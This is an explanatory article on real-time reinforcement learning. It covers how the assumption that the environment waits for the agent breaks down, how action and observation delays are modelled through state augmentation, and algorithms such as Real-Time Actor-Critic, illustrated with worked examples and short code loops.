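# Real-time reinforcement learning and the assumption that the environment waits

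## What it means for the environment to wait, and how to check whether it does

Most reinforcement learning theory and standard software assumes that the environment waits for the agent, the program that learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The environment stays fixed while the agent chooses an action, advances by one step, and then stays fixed again. A robot arm, road traffic or a video game running at normal speed keeps changing while the agent computes, so the situation may be different by the time the agent has chosen. Real-time reinforcement learning deals with these cases.

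### The vocabulary, and where the assumption sits in it

The field takes many of its terms from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they define the agent as the thing that learns and decides, and the environment as everything outside it. The environment includes anything the agent cannot change at will, so it usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors.

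A standard exercise is to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track. The state describes the situation, here with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The two actions are pushing left and pushing right. The reward is a number that defines the goal, for instance +1 for every step on which the pole stays up.

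The agent and environment interact in steps numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and the new state Sₜ₊₁. A Markov decision process describes such an environment mathematically. It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The pole's angle alone would not be enough, since a pole leaning at five degrees may be falling or swinging back up.

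A policy, written π, is the agent's way of behaving: π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses a when the state is s. The quantity it tries to maximise is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, applies per step, so its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) calculate that a discount of 0.5 per second is about 0.98 per step for a robot that samples its sensors every 30 milliseconds.

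The value function v(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-function q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. Because Gₜ equals Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, the value of a state must equal the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and many learning algorithms adjust their estimates to bring them closer to satisfying it. An agent with a good estimate of the Q-function for the best possible policy only has to pick the action with the highest estimated value.

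The assumption that the environment waits is already present in p(s′, r | s, a), where s is both the state the agent observes when choosing an action and the state in which it takes that action. The formula has no term for the time spent choosing, so it is correct only if nothing important changes during that time. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, calls this the "implicit pause-able environment assumption"; Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) had already warned of its effects in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the Montreal research institute Mila, points out that the agent is also usually assumed to stand idle while the environment moves to its next state. This kind of interaction is called turn-based, or synchronous. When the environment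 keeps changing while the agent computes, the interaction is called real-time, or asynchronous.

Sutton and Barto write in a footnote that they restrict themselves to discrete time "to keep things as simple as possible". They add that a time step need not be a fixed interval of real time and can be any successive stage of deciding and acting. But lengthening the step to match a slow agent's computation time still leaves its actions one step late. Suppose a robot needs 100 milliseconds to choose an action, and its designer sets the step to 100 milliseconds. The action chosen from the state at the start of the step is ready only at the end, and in the meantime the robot is still carrying out the previous action. The next state therefore results from the previous action, whereas the action a in p(s′, r | s, a) is the new one.

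### A loop that waits and a loop that does not

In code the assumption takes up one line. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introductory page of a widely used library of practice environments, teaches a loop that comes down to this once the housekeeping is gone:

```
state = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.choose(state)             # the environment stands still here
    state, reward, done = env.step(action)   # it moves only here
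```

The simulated pole moves only while `env.step` runs. However long `agent.choose` takes, the pole stays at the same angle until the agent returns an action, so the delay doesn't affect the agent's score.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Realtime Reasoning Gym*, a set of games for testing agents built on language models, put a limit on the thinking. Their loop has roughly this shape:

```
while not done:
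    action = agent.choose(state, limit)      # empty if the limit passes first
    if action is None:
        action = DEFAULT
    state, reward, done = env.step(action)
```

Each pass through this loop is a frame, one step of the environment's clock, which advances whether or not the agent has decided. If the agent has supplied no action for a frame, the default action occurs, which may mean doing nothing or repeating the last action. Frames filled by the default action are periods of inaction, even if the machine is moving.

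The limit in these games can be set in seconds or in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the game moves on each time the model has produced that many. Counting tokens makes results reproducible on any hardware, but counting seconds is closer to what a deployed agent will face.

The short loop above doesn't specify what happens to a computation that the limit interrupts. If the program discards it and starts again from each new frame, an agent that always needs longer than one frame will never act. The Stanford SALT Lab's project page for the same games describes a planning agent that instead resumes its unfinished reasoning in the next frame. That agent does eventually act, but its action may be based on a situation several frames old.

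The agent's code alone doesn't show whether the environment waits. *Real-Time Gym*, a library for connecting robots and video games to standard learning algorithms, leaves the first loop unchanged but changes what `env.step` does. The call pauses the program until the next time step begins, then sends the action and returns a fresh observation. The agent computes its next action while the drone or the game carries on. If the agent takes too long, the step times out.

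### Why the convention arose, and where it does no harm

For much of the field's history, it was reasonable to assume that the environment waits. Travnik and colleagues find this assumption in software libraries such as RL-Glue, BURLAP and OpenAI Gym, which all offer a function that accepts an action and immediately returns the new state and reward. In backgammon or a simulated control problem, the time the agent takes does not affect the result, so the software does not need to track it. A simulator can produce the next state on request when doing so takes little computation. Later libraries kept this design. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents its library as the successor to OpenAI Gym, built on the same interface.

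Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call an environment dynamic for an agent if it can change while the agent is deliberating, and static if it cannot. They call it semidynamic if the environment stays the same but the agent's score changes with time. They classify chess without a clock, poker and backgammon as static, chess with a clock as semidynamic, and driving a taxi, controlling a refinery and picking parts from a conveyor belt as dynamic.

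The difference between semidynamic and dynamic environments matters to a designer because it determines whether a delay can make a decision wrong. A slow chess player loses time on the clock, but the chosen move is as good on the board as it was when the thinking began, so the designer can account for the delay by subtracting a penalty from the score. A slow taxi also loses time, but its decision to change lanes may be wrong by the time the wheels turn, because another car has moved into the gap.

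Russell and Norvig's simulator, in the same chapter, does not preserve the distinction between environments that wait and those that don't. It collects an action from every agent before it updates anything in the world, even processes such as rain that no agent controls. The streets around a simulated taxi therefore stay frozen while the agent computes its next action. Russell and Norvig remark that an agent that works in the simulator should also work in a real environment with the same kinds of percepts and actions. This is reasonable for backgammon, but it holds for the taxi only if the agent computes so quickly that the freezing made no difference.

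Board games without a clock are the clearest case in which assuming turn-taking is harmless, because the players really do take turns. The assumption is also harmless when the result won't be used to control anything outside the simulator, as when an engineer wants a design or a schedule and doesn't much mind whether the search takes an hour or a night. When a simulator is used to train a policy for a physical machine, the assumption causes no problems during training, but it does once the policy controls the motors.

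Finally, the assumption is harmless when the agent computes much faster than anything of interest in the environment changes. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) lists this, along with pausing the simulator, among the tricks people have used to apply the turn-based framework to real-time problems. Travnik and colleagues give the original 1983 cart-and-pole experiment as an example, because the time between actions was too short for the pole to fall beyond recovery. Two of Sutton and Barto's examples show that the speed required depends on the task. In one, an agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates for a vat of bacteria, and lower-level controllers do the rest; a delay of a tenth of a second is unlikely to affect the bacteria. In the other, an agent sets the voltages on a robot arm's motors, and the textbook says it needs "low-latency information" about the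 positions and velocities of the joints.

Agents built on large language models have made this last defence harder to use. As the SALT Lab notes, the time they take to think "is not negligible", and an agent that thinks for a long time may miss an opportunity or fail to respond to something urgent. A model that reasons for half a minute before each action can treat far fewer environments as static than a policy that computes in a millisecond.

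### The latency check

The quickest way to test whether an environment waits is to delay the agent's actions. The tester records a sequence of actions and replays it twice with the same random seed, once at full speed and once with a one-second pause before each action. If both runs pass through the same states and earn the same score, the environment is static. If the states match but the slower run scores worse, it is semidynamic. If the states differ, the environment did not wait. A physical machine has no seed to fix, so the tester has to compare several runs at each speed, preferably where a late action cannot hurt anyone.

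If an environment does not wait, the next step is to find out how far it moves during one decision, which takes two measurements. The first is the frame time, which is worth measuring because it can differ from the specification. In *Real-Time Gym*'s documentation, steps with a nominal length of 20 milliseconds average 20 on Windows 11, but individual steps range from 15 to 31 because the operating system's sleep function works in units of about 16 milliseconds. On the same machine under Linux, the library easily keeps to steps of 2 milliseconds.

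The other measurement is the inference time, the time the agent needs to turn an observation into an action. It should be measured on the hardware that the agent will use in deployment, and should include input processing and any network delay. An agent whose average inference time is short enough can still miss deadlines. For example, if a policy usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes 40 one time in a hundred, its average is about 10 milliseconds. In a game that runs at 60 frames per second, that average fits within a frame, but the agent will miss its deadline roughly 36 times a minute. Whether this matters depends on when the delays occur, and an agent that computes for longer in difficult situations will tend to be late in those situations.

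The next step is to divide the inference time by the length of a frame. At 60 frames per second a frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so an inference time of 100 milliseconds spans six frames. An action based on frame 0 takes effect in frame 6, and the delay, which is the number of frames between the observation and the action's effect, is six. An inference of 101 milliseconds would just miss frame 6 and have to wait for frame 7. If the agent takes 100 milliseconds and begins its next computation at once, it makes ten decisions a second, and the environment uses the default action in five of every six frames. With the same inference time, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres between the camera image and the turn of the wheel. The same division works when the clock counts tokens. If a game advances every 8,192 tokens, an answer of 20,000 tokens is ready during the third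 frame.

Actions can be delayed even when the quotient is below one. If the environment accepts actions only at the start of a frame, as environments built with *Real-Time Gym* do, an action that is ready after one millisecond still takes effect a frame later. A large quotient, on the other hand, can be harmless. If an agent that needs 100 milliseconds sampled the vat of bacteria sixty times a second, the delay would also be six frames, but the yield would probably be no worse. The quotient gives the age of the agent's information in frames, but someone who knows the task has to judge how long an action remains the right one.

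Inference may also be only part of the delay. The tutorial for *Real-Time Gym* uses a simulated drone whose commands take 20 to 50 milliseconds to arrive. The drone reports its position every 10 milliseconds, and each report takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to come back, so the latest report may be 60 milliseconds old. Adding up to 50 milliseconds for inference and 50 for the command to arrive gives a worst case of 160 milliseconds. With 50-millisecond steps, that is between three and four steps, of which inference accounts for one. In the tutorial's sample run, a script sends five move commands followed by stop commands, and the reported position keeps changing for two more readings after the first stop command.

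The surest way to find out what happens in a frame for which no action arrives is, again, to withhold an action and watch. Some motor controllers hold their last command, which keeps a drone flying in its old direction, while others fall back to zero, which leaves it hovering. *Real-Time Gym* requires users to choose a default action, which it applies when an episode begins, and the drone tutorial uses zero velocity. For deliberate interruptions, the tutorial suggests landing the drone. No default is neutral in every environment. In Freeway, a game in *Realtime Reasoning Gym*, the player crosses busy roads, and a default of staying put can leave the player in the path of a car. Anyone judging an agent needs to know the default as well as the delay, because with a delay of six frames the default may determine most of what the agent appears to do.

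### Two subjects with similar names

In work on language models, "asynchronous reinforcement learning" usually refers to how the training hardware is organised. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, which they used to train a model with 106 billion parameters. One group of processors generates the model's attempts at its tasks, and another uses those attempts to improve the model. In synchronous training, the generating processors stop after each batch until the improved model is ready, whereas in asynchronous training they continue with the old model, so the learning always draws on slightly outdated attempts. This removes waiting between two parts of the training system, but the environment may still wait for the model. For example, a mathematics problem does not change while the model works on it, whether the training is synchronous or asynchronous.

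Real-time dynamic programming, which Sutton and Barto cover in a section of their book, is a planning method for an agent that already knows the function p(s′, r | s, a). Classical dynamic programming computes the value of every state in repeated sweeps. The real-time variant updates states as the agent visits them and skips those it never visits. "Real-time" here means that updates are interleaved with the agent's actions. In its standard form, the method still assumes an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the environment stays in state s until the update is complete and the agent has chosen its action.

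## Writing the agent's delay into the decision problem

The usual way to account for the time an agent spends choosing an action is state augmentation, which adds to the state the actions that the agent has chosen but the environment has not yet carried out. This turns a problem with a delay back into an ordinary Markov decision process. If this always works, the turn-taking assumption seems harmless, because a designer can keep every standard algorithm and give it a longer input.

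### One step to choose an action

Ramstedt and Pal start from an environment E with transition probabilities p and rewards r. Once the agent's policy π is fixed as well, no choices remain, and the two together form a single random process that moves from state to state. In turn-based interaction the probability of moving from s to s′ is

κ(s′ | s) = Σₐ p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

The agent draws an action a from its policy in state s, and the environment then changes state according to s and a. The same s appears in both the policy and the transition probability because the environment waits while the agent chooses its action.

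In their real-time version the agent has exactly one time step to choose. The process now runs over pairs (s, u), where u is the action in progress, chosen one step earlier:

κ(s′, u′ | s, u) = p(s′ | s, u) π(u′ | s, u).

While the environment moves from s to s′ under the old action u, the agent chooses u′, which takes effect in the next step. The policy has to take both s and u into account. For example, a pole leaning slightly to the left will move differently when the motor is pushing the cart left than when it is pushing right, even if the four numbers that describe the cart and pole are the same. For the first step, u is a fixed default action.

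Standard algorithms expect an environment that waits, so Ramstedt and Pal also define an augmented environment, RTMDP(E), that waits but behaves as if it didn't. Its state is the pair (s, u). When the agent supplies a new action a, the environment moves according to u, pays the reward r(s, u), and stores a for the next step. As a wrapper around an existing simulator this takes three lines:

```
def step(self, a):
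    s, reward, done = self.env.step(self.u)   # the earlier action takes effect
    self.u = a                                # the new action waits one step
    return (s, self.u), reward, done
```

Their first theorem is that any policy produces the same random process whether it interacts with E in real time or with RTMDP(E) in turns. The proof applies the turn-based formula to the augmented environment, which gives a sum over every new action a the agent might choose. Since the environment copies the chosen action into the next state with certainty, only the term with a = u′ remains. That term is p(s′ | s, u) π(u′ | s, u), which is the real-time formula.

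The second theorem shows the converse, that real-time interaction can reproduce turn-based interaction. Ramstedt and Pal add one bit to the state of a turn-based environment to mark whose turn it is. The environment changes state and gives a reward only on its own turn. Two real-time steps then make up one turn, and taking every second step and dropping the extra bit and the action in progress recovers the original turn-based process. An algorithm designed for real-time interaction can therefore also learn chess or Go.

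Both theorems assume that choosing an action takes exactly one step. An agent that finishes early has to wait for the next step before its action takes effect, and an agent that needs longer has to split its computation into stages that each fit into a step. Ramstedt and Pal consider it ideal for a step to last exactly as long as inference, so that the agent starts its next computation as soon as it finishes the last.

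### Why Q-learning needs two updates, and how Real-Time Actor-Critic avoids this

In the augmented environment the Q-function has three arguments, the state s, the action in progress u and the new choice a. Its Bellman equation for the best policy is

Q(s, u, a) = r(s, u) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a, a′) ].

The new action a affects neither the reward r(s, u) nor the next state s′, both of which depend on u. It appears only in the next Q-value, as the action then in progress. Suppose all estimates start at zero. The first update of Q(s, u, a) adds the reward for u, which is the same for every a, so the agent learns nothing about its choice of a. One step later the environment carries out a, and an update of Q(s′, a, a′) records the reward for it. Q(s, u, a), which the agent uses to choose a, reflects the difference between a good and a bad choice only after the algorithm updates it again. Learning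 the effect of an action therefore takes two updates, compared with one in the turn-based problem. By the same reasoning, it takes K + 1 updates with a queue of K pending actions.

Part of this work is unnecessary, because the algorithm is learning from data something the designer already knew, that the chosen action becomes the action in progress. Real-Time Actor-Critic (RTAC) builds that knowledge in. Like other actor-critic methods, it trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how well the policy will do. Ramstedt and Pal based it on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an established algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as steering angles. SAC learns from a memory of past steps, many of which it collected under earlier versions of its policy.

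That memory is why SAC's critic is a Q-function. If a stored step says that action a led from s to s′, and the current policy would now choose something else in s, nobody knows where that other action would have led. The critic therefore has to take the action as an input. In the real-time problem, however, a stored step says that u led from s to s′, and this remains true whatever the agent chooses in the meantime. RTAC can draw a fresh action a from the current policy, attach it to the stored s′, and obtain a valid next pair (s′, a). Its critic only has to estimate the value of pairs:

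v(s, u) = r(s, u) + γ E[ v(s′, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | s, u).

This equation has the same form as the turn-based equation for a Q-function, and one update is again enough to record the reward for an action. The actor improves by shifting towards actions with a higher v(s′, a). Because the critic no longer needs the actor's latest output as input, one neural network can serve as both actor and critic.

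Ramstedt and Pal compared the two algorithms on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent moves a simulated body, with eight training runs per task. SAC did worse in the real-time versions than in the turn-based ones, although it received the action in progress as part of its input. RTAC learned much faster than SAC in the real-time versions and reached higher returns. In four of the six tasks, including Ant and Humanoid, which have the largest state and action spaces, RTAC with the delay outperformed SAC without it.

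A delay cannot make a task easier, since an agent without one could always imitate an agent with one. RTAC's advantage over turn-based SAC must therefore come from another part of its design, and Ramstedt and Pal suspect the shared network. But RTAC kept much of its lead over SAC in the real-time tasks when they ran it with separate networks, which is better evidence that the new critic is responsible. The shared network needed a technique that keeps the critic's targets on a constant scale, so they applied the same technique to SAC for a fair comparison.

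They also trained agents to drive in Avenue, a simulator built on a game engine. The agent saw one 256-by-64-pixel greyscale image and the car's velocity, and controlled the steering and pedals. It earned reward for speed along the road and lost reward for touching pedestrians or other cars. Over four runs on each of two tasks, RTAC with the delay again did better than SAC without it.

In all of these comparisons, the augmented environment imposed a one-step delay, however long the network took. The first theorem justifies this for an agent that always needs one step. The results do not show what happens to agents that need five steps, or sometimes one and sometimes five.

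### Delays of several frames

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) had already developed a theory of longer delays in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*. They distinguish observations that arrive late, actions that take effect late and costs that the agent incurs in one step but that are counted in a later one. They show that a decision process with such delays, constant or random, reduces to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. Late costs cause no difficulty if the calculation discounts them properly. Ramstedt and Pal note that their augmented environment is equivalent to one with a constant delay of one step.

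For a constant delay of K frames the augmented state consists of the last state the agent has seen and the K actions it has chosen since:

x = (s, a₁, a₂, …, a_K), an element of S × A^K.

In each frame, the oldest action leaves the queue and the newest joins it. *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) calls action delays and observation delays "two sides of the same coin". For example, if a camera image arrives two frames late and the brakes respond three frames after the command, the brakes respond to a situation that is five frames old. The total delay would be the same if the camera took three frames and the brakes two.

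If the environment has |S| states and |A| actions, the augmented one has |S| × |A|^K states for a delay of K steps. A policy that takes 100 milliseconds at 60 frames per second has a six-frame delay, so an agent with nine actions has 531,441 possible action queues for every state. Walsh and colleagues prove that, for some environments, even the smallest ordinary decision process that represents them has a number of states that grows exponentially with the delay. They also prove that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case quickly. In their experiments, planning over augmented states became infeasible beyond a delay of five steps.

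Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, find the same growth in policy iteration, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs is proportional to |S| × |A|^K. When they trained a table-based Q-learner on augmented states in a maze, the table did not fit in memory at delays above 15.

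A neural network can take the K pending actions as extra inputs, so it doesn't need a table row for every queue, but the number of combinations it has to learn about still grows exponentially with K. On a version of the cart-and-pole task with random changes to the masses, Derman and colleagues' augmented network did moderately well up to a delay of 15 and failed at 25. A network that ignored the delay failed badly at a delay of five.

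### A light that flips

A small example separates the computation needed to find the best policy from the reward lost to the delay itself. A light is on or off, and it flips with probability 0.1 in each frame. The agent's action in each frame is "on" or "off", and it scores 1 if the action matches the light. Its actions don't affect the light. With a delay of d frames, each action is based on the light's state d frames earlier.

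Let q(d) be the probability that the light is in the same condition as it was d frames ago. It will be in that condition one frame later if it was there and did not flip, or if it was not there and did:

q(d + 1) = 0.9 q(d) + 0.1 (1 − q(d)) = 0.1 + 0.8 q(d).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q(d + 1) − ½ = 0.8 (q(d) − ½), so the advantage over guessing shrinks by a fifth with each frame. It starts at ½, since q(0) = 1, and therefore

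q(d) = (1 + 0.8^d) / 2.

This is always above one half, so the agent does best to repeat what it last saw, and q(d) is the best average score it can achieve.

| Delay in frames | Augmented states | Best score per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.554 |
| 25 | 67,108,864 | 0.502 |

The example comes from Derman and colleagues, who prove the general case. If the light flips with probability p, where p is at least one half, the best discounted return at delay m is (1 + (2p − 1)^m) / (2(1 − γ)). A flip probability of 0.9 gives the same scores as 0.1, because the agent can rely on the light changing almost every frame. Delay does not lower the return at p = 1, where the light changes every frame, but at p = 0.5 the agent can only guess after even one frame of delay.

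No algorithm can score above 0.664 at a delay of five, because the agent already uses everything it knows. In this case the pending actions carry no information about the light, so a designer could drop them and reduce the 64 augmented states to two without changing the best score.

### Predicting the present from the queue

In many environments, the pending actions matter mainly because they help to predict the environment's current state. Walsh and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Model Based Simulation. The agent learns how the environment responds to single actions, starts from the last state it has seen, and applies the pending actions one after another, each time assuming the most likely outcome. It then acts as if the predicted state were the current one. If the environment is finite and deterministic, the prediction is exact and planning takes only polynomial time.

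When outcomes are random, Walsh and colleagues can only bound the error in the estimated values. If each action has its most likely outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, and R is the largest reward, the error is at most γδR/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99R, while an agent that earned the largest reward forever would have a return of only 100R. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, even in a fairly predictable environment. The method did better in practice, performing about as well as the best learner on augmented states in a maze where moves succeeded only 70% of the time.

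The loss from ignoring the delay varied greatly between tasks. Walsh and colleagues also tested Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. At many delays, a simple learner that looked only at the last observation did almost as well as Model Based Simulation, because a single action changes little. In the maze, similar learners failed as the delay grew.

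Derman and colleagues' algorithm, Delayed-Q, also predicts the current state by running a learned model forward through the queue, but it works with neural networks and continuous states. It rests on a theorem that offers an alternative to augmentation. For a given start, a policy can achieve the best possible return by looking only at the original state, though in general its rule has to change from frame to frame. Delayed-Q's rule changes because its prediction depends on the queue, so the same observed state can lead to different actions at different times. It beat both standard Q-learning and Q-learning on augmented states in 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps.

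Some of those results depended on help that a deployed agent would not have. In the Atari games, Derman and colleagues used the game simulator itself to make the predictions, since learning to predict images was still too hard. In the cart-and-pole task, the pole falls within about ten steps if the first actions are random, so at a delay of 25 steps it would fall before the agent's first choice took effect. To prevent this, they filled the initial queue with good actions from an agent trained without delay. A real-time agent would also need time to make 25 successive predictions before each choice, which would add to the delay the predictions are meant to correct.

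A single predicted state can also mislead. Derman and colleagues imagine an object that drifts left or right from a starting point and tends to keep going in the same direction. After a long delay it is far to one side, but a single estimate may place it in the middle, where it almost certainly is not. The agent needs the whole probability distribution over current states, which researchers call its belief. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) predicts this belief. The reward for an action in the augmented problem is then its average reward over the states the environment might now be in.

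Beliefs can also help shrink the augmented state. On a grid without walls, "left, then right" and "right, then left" leave a robot in the same cell, so it can treat the two queues alike. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, merge all augmented states that imply the same belief. If the environment is deterministic, merging leaves no more states than the original environment had and preserves the best policy, and the standard bound on how much data Q-learning needs no longer depends on the length of the delay. If outcomes are random, two queues rarely imply exactly the same belief, so Lee and colleagues merge states whose beliefs are close and bound the resulting loss. In MuJoCo, a version for continuous control outperformed strong augmentation-based methods, particularly at long delays.

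This does not contradict the exponential lower bound of Walsh and colleagues, which concerns the worst case, where different queues produce different probability distributions. When the structure of the environment allows queues to be merged, merging can remove many of the states that augmentation adds, but it does not recover the reward lost to the delay because it preserves only the best policy under that delay.

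Another approach is to use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to learn what matters in the history. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys this approach alongside augmentation, prediction, training under varied conditions and methods with explicit safety constraints. According to the survey, recurrent networks spare the designer from choosing how much history to keep, but they need more memory and computation and are harder to train. In Derman and colleagues' Atari tests, a recurrent policy that was not told the delay did no better than the network with the queue or even the one that ignored the delay. Their theorem suggests that a longer memory of observations doesn't help because older states add nothing to the last one seen.

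### Delays that vary

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ramstedt and Pal's paper asked how the method would handle jitter, irregular timing that could squeeze several state changes into one step. Ramstedt took up random delays the following year with Bouteiller and other colleagues. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), they measured the delays between a computer and a flying robot connected by WiFi. Most were short, but some lasted as long as a second.

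Their augmented state is an element of S × A^K × ℕ². It contains the last observation, the last K actions, the observation delay and the action delay, where K is the longest total delay the design allows. A variant of the light example shows why the delays belong in the state. Suppose the light flips with probability 0.9 each frame and the agent's information is alternately one and two frames old. An agent that knows the age of each observation reverses the observed light when the information is one frame old and copies it when the information is two frames old, scoring 0.86 on average. An agent that doesn't know the age scores 0.54 if it always reverses and 0.46 if it always copies.

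In practice, these numbers come from timestamps. Each action carries the time at which the agent began to compute it, and each observation carries the time at which the robot finished recording it. The agent and the robot can then discard any message older than the latest one they have. With steps of 20 milliseconds, a message that took longer than 80 milliseconds almost always arrived after a newer one, so the queue did not have to cover a full second.

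Ramstedt and colleagues' algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic, extends the idea behind RTAC. An action doesn't affect what the agent observes until its full delay has passed. When the algorithm replays an old sequence from memory, it can therefore replace the recent actions in the queue with those the current policy would choose, and the recorded observations and rewards remain valid until the delay has passed. A longer delay lets it reuse a longer stretch of old experience. The algorithm reduces to RTAC when the action delay is one step and there is no observation delay.

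DCAC clearly outperformed SAC and RTAC in MuJoCo tasks with a constant total delay of five steps, although all three received the same augmented input. With delays drawn from WiFi measurements, it again clearly outperformed both, except on Ant, where all three failed. SAC without the augmented input produced nearly random results on the simplest task with only one step of delay.

A designer can also make random delays constant by padding each one to the length of the longest. One scheme in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) does this for agents that cannot know in advance how long an action will take to arrive. The agent sends a packet containing a separate sequence of actions for each possible arrival time, and the receiving side picks the sequence for the actual arrival time. As long as no delay exceeds h, the action meant for frame t + h always takes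 effect in that frame.

Padding simplifies the problem, but it delays every action by the maximum delay. Suppose the light again flips with probability 0.1, and the age of the agent's information rises from one frame to five before a new observation resets it to one. An agent that always uses the newest observation scores 0.769 on average. If the designer pads every delay to five frames, the agent scores 0.664.

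Observations may also arrive in the wrong order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) assumes that the agent uses them in the order the environment produced them. In its example, the state from time 3 arrives at time 4, but the agent has to set it aside until the state from time 2 arrives at time 5. Ramstedt and colleagues would use the newer state at once and discard the older one when it arrived. This loses nothing if each observation reveals the full state, but it may lose information if observations are partial. For example, a late camera image can show an object that the newer image misses. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025), most earlier methods assumed constant delays, and the few that allowed random ones required a fully visible state and observations in order. That paper addresses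 random delays when observations are partial and can arrive out of order.

### What the equivalence leaves out

A fixed delay does not mathematically require a new kind of decision process. The augmented process is an ordinary Markov decision process, its best policy is the best that any agent with that delay can follow, and existing convergence proofs apply to it. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht published this reduction sixteen years before Ramstedt and Pal's paper. Ramstedt and Pal defend a separate name by arguing that the older model describes delays outside the agent, while theirs describes the time the agent takes to choose. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper recommended acceptance but asked them to narrow their claim to novelty and cite the earlier paper by Travnik and colleagues. The stronger argument for their formulation is that it led them to RTAC, which they found by looking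 at what happens between two steps, something a designer who sees only a larger state space has no reason to do.

The turn-based assumption can still do harm. The equivalence between the real-time problem and the augmented one helps only a designer who augments the state. With the original state, SAC's results were nearly random at one step of delay. To augment the state, the designer has to know the delay, or at least its upper limit, and may face a problem too large to solve. The best policy for the augmented problem can still earn far less than the best policy for an environment that waits. An agent that scores 1.0 on the light in a paused simulator will score at most 0.664 with a delay of five frames, however well its designer describes the state.

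The usual model of a K-frame delay also assumes that the agent issues a new action in every frame. That assumption suits a slow network connection, which can carry many messages at once, but not a single processor that needs five frames for each decision and must finish one before starting the next. An agent running on that processor acts on the light only once every five frames. If the environment repeats the last action in between, the information behind each action is five frames old in the action's first frame and nine in its last. The average score drops from 0.664 to 0.610. S × A^K alone does not describe this arrangement, but a designer can add to the state a counter for the frames since the last decision.

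Another NeurIPS reviewer questioned whether the work was necessary, since most methods now compute an action within milliseconds even on a robot's own hardware, and suggested testing agents that ranged from very fast to very slow. The objection holds only where the agent is much faster than its environment. A third reviewer complained that the definition of the real-time problem did not match its motivation. This reviewer has a point, because no quantity in the definition represents inference time. The agent takes one time step to choose an action, and the length of that step is set outside the model.

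Treating the delay as given ignores the designer's choice of network, which affects the delay. Suppose a designer can use a large network that always recognises the light correctly but takes five frames, or a small one that takes one frame and misreads the light 10% of the time. The large network scores 0.664. The small one scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, since it is also right when it misreads a light that then flips. It would still be better at any accuracy above about 70.5%. Each network has its own augmented process, and solving one gives the best policy for that network but doesn't show whether the other network would do better.

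The agent can also choose its own delay. It might think for one frame in one situation and four in another. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) treats augmentation as the natural description when the delay is fixed and the agent does nothing new while it waits. When the agent chooses its delay and a faster policy acts in the meantime, the paper uses a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary.

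## Choosing how often the agent acts

A designer can choose how often an agent acts, up to the limit set by inference time. The time between actions, called the cycle time, changes the learning problem even if every action takes effect immediately. A shorter cycle should help. An agent that acts 50 times a second can repeat each choice five times to behave like one that acts 10 times a second, so the best policy at the higher rate can achieve at least as much reward. It can also correct an error after 20 milliseconds instead of 100.

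In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) found that two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning (DQN) and its counterpart for continuous actions, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), often learned worse policies as the time steps got shorter. A policy at least as good existed with shorter steps, but the algorithms failed to find it.

### The problem without steps

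Many robots and games move in steps only because a controller samples them. Tallec and colleagues therefore start from a differential equation,

ds/dt = F(s, a),

in which F gives the speed and direction in which the state changes while the agent applies action a. For the cart and pole, F contains the equations of motion. The return becomes an integral,

G = ∫₀^∞ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) dt,

where r is now a reward per second and γ a discount per second. An agent that chooses an action every δt seconds and holds it in between faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with a reward of r δt per step and a discount factor of γ^δt. As δt shrinks, the value function of that process converges to the continuous one.

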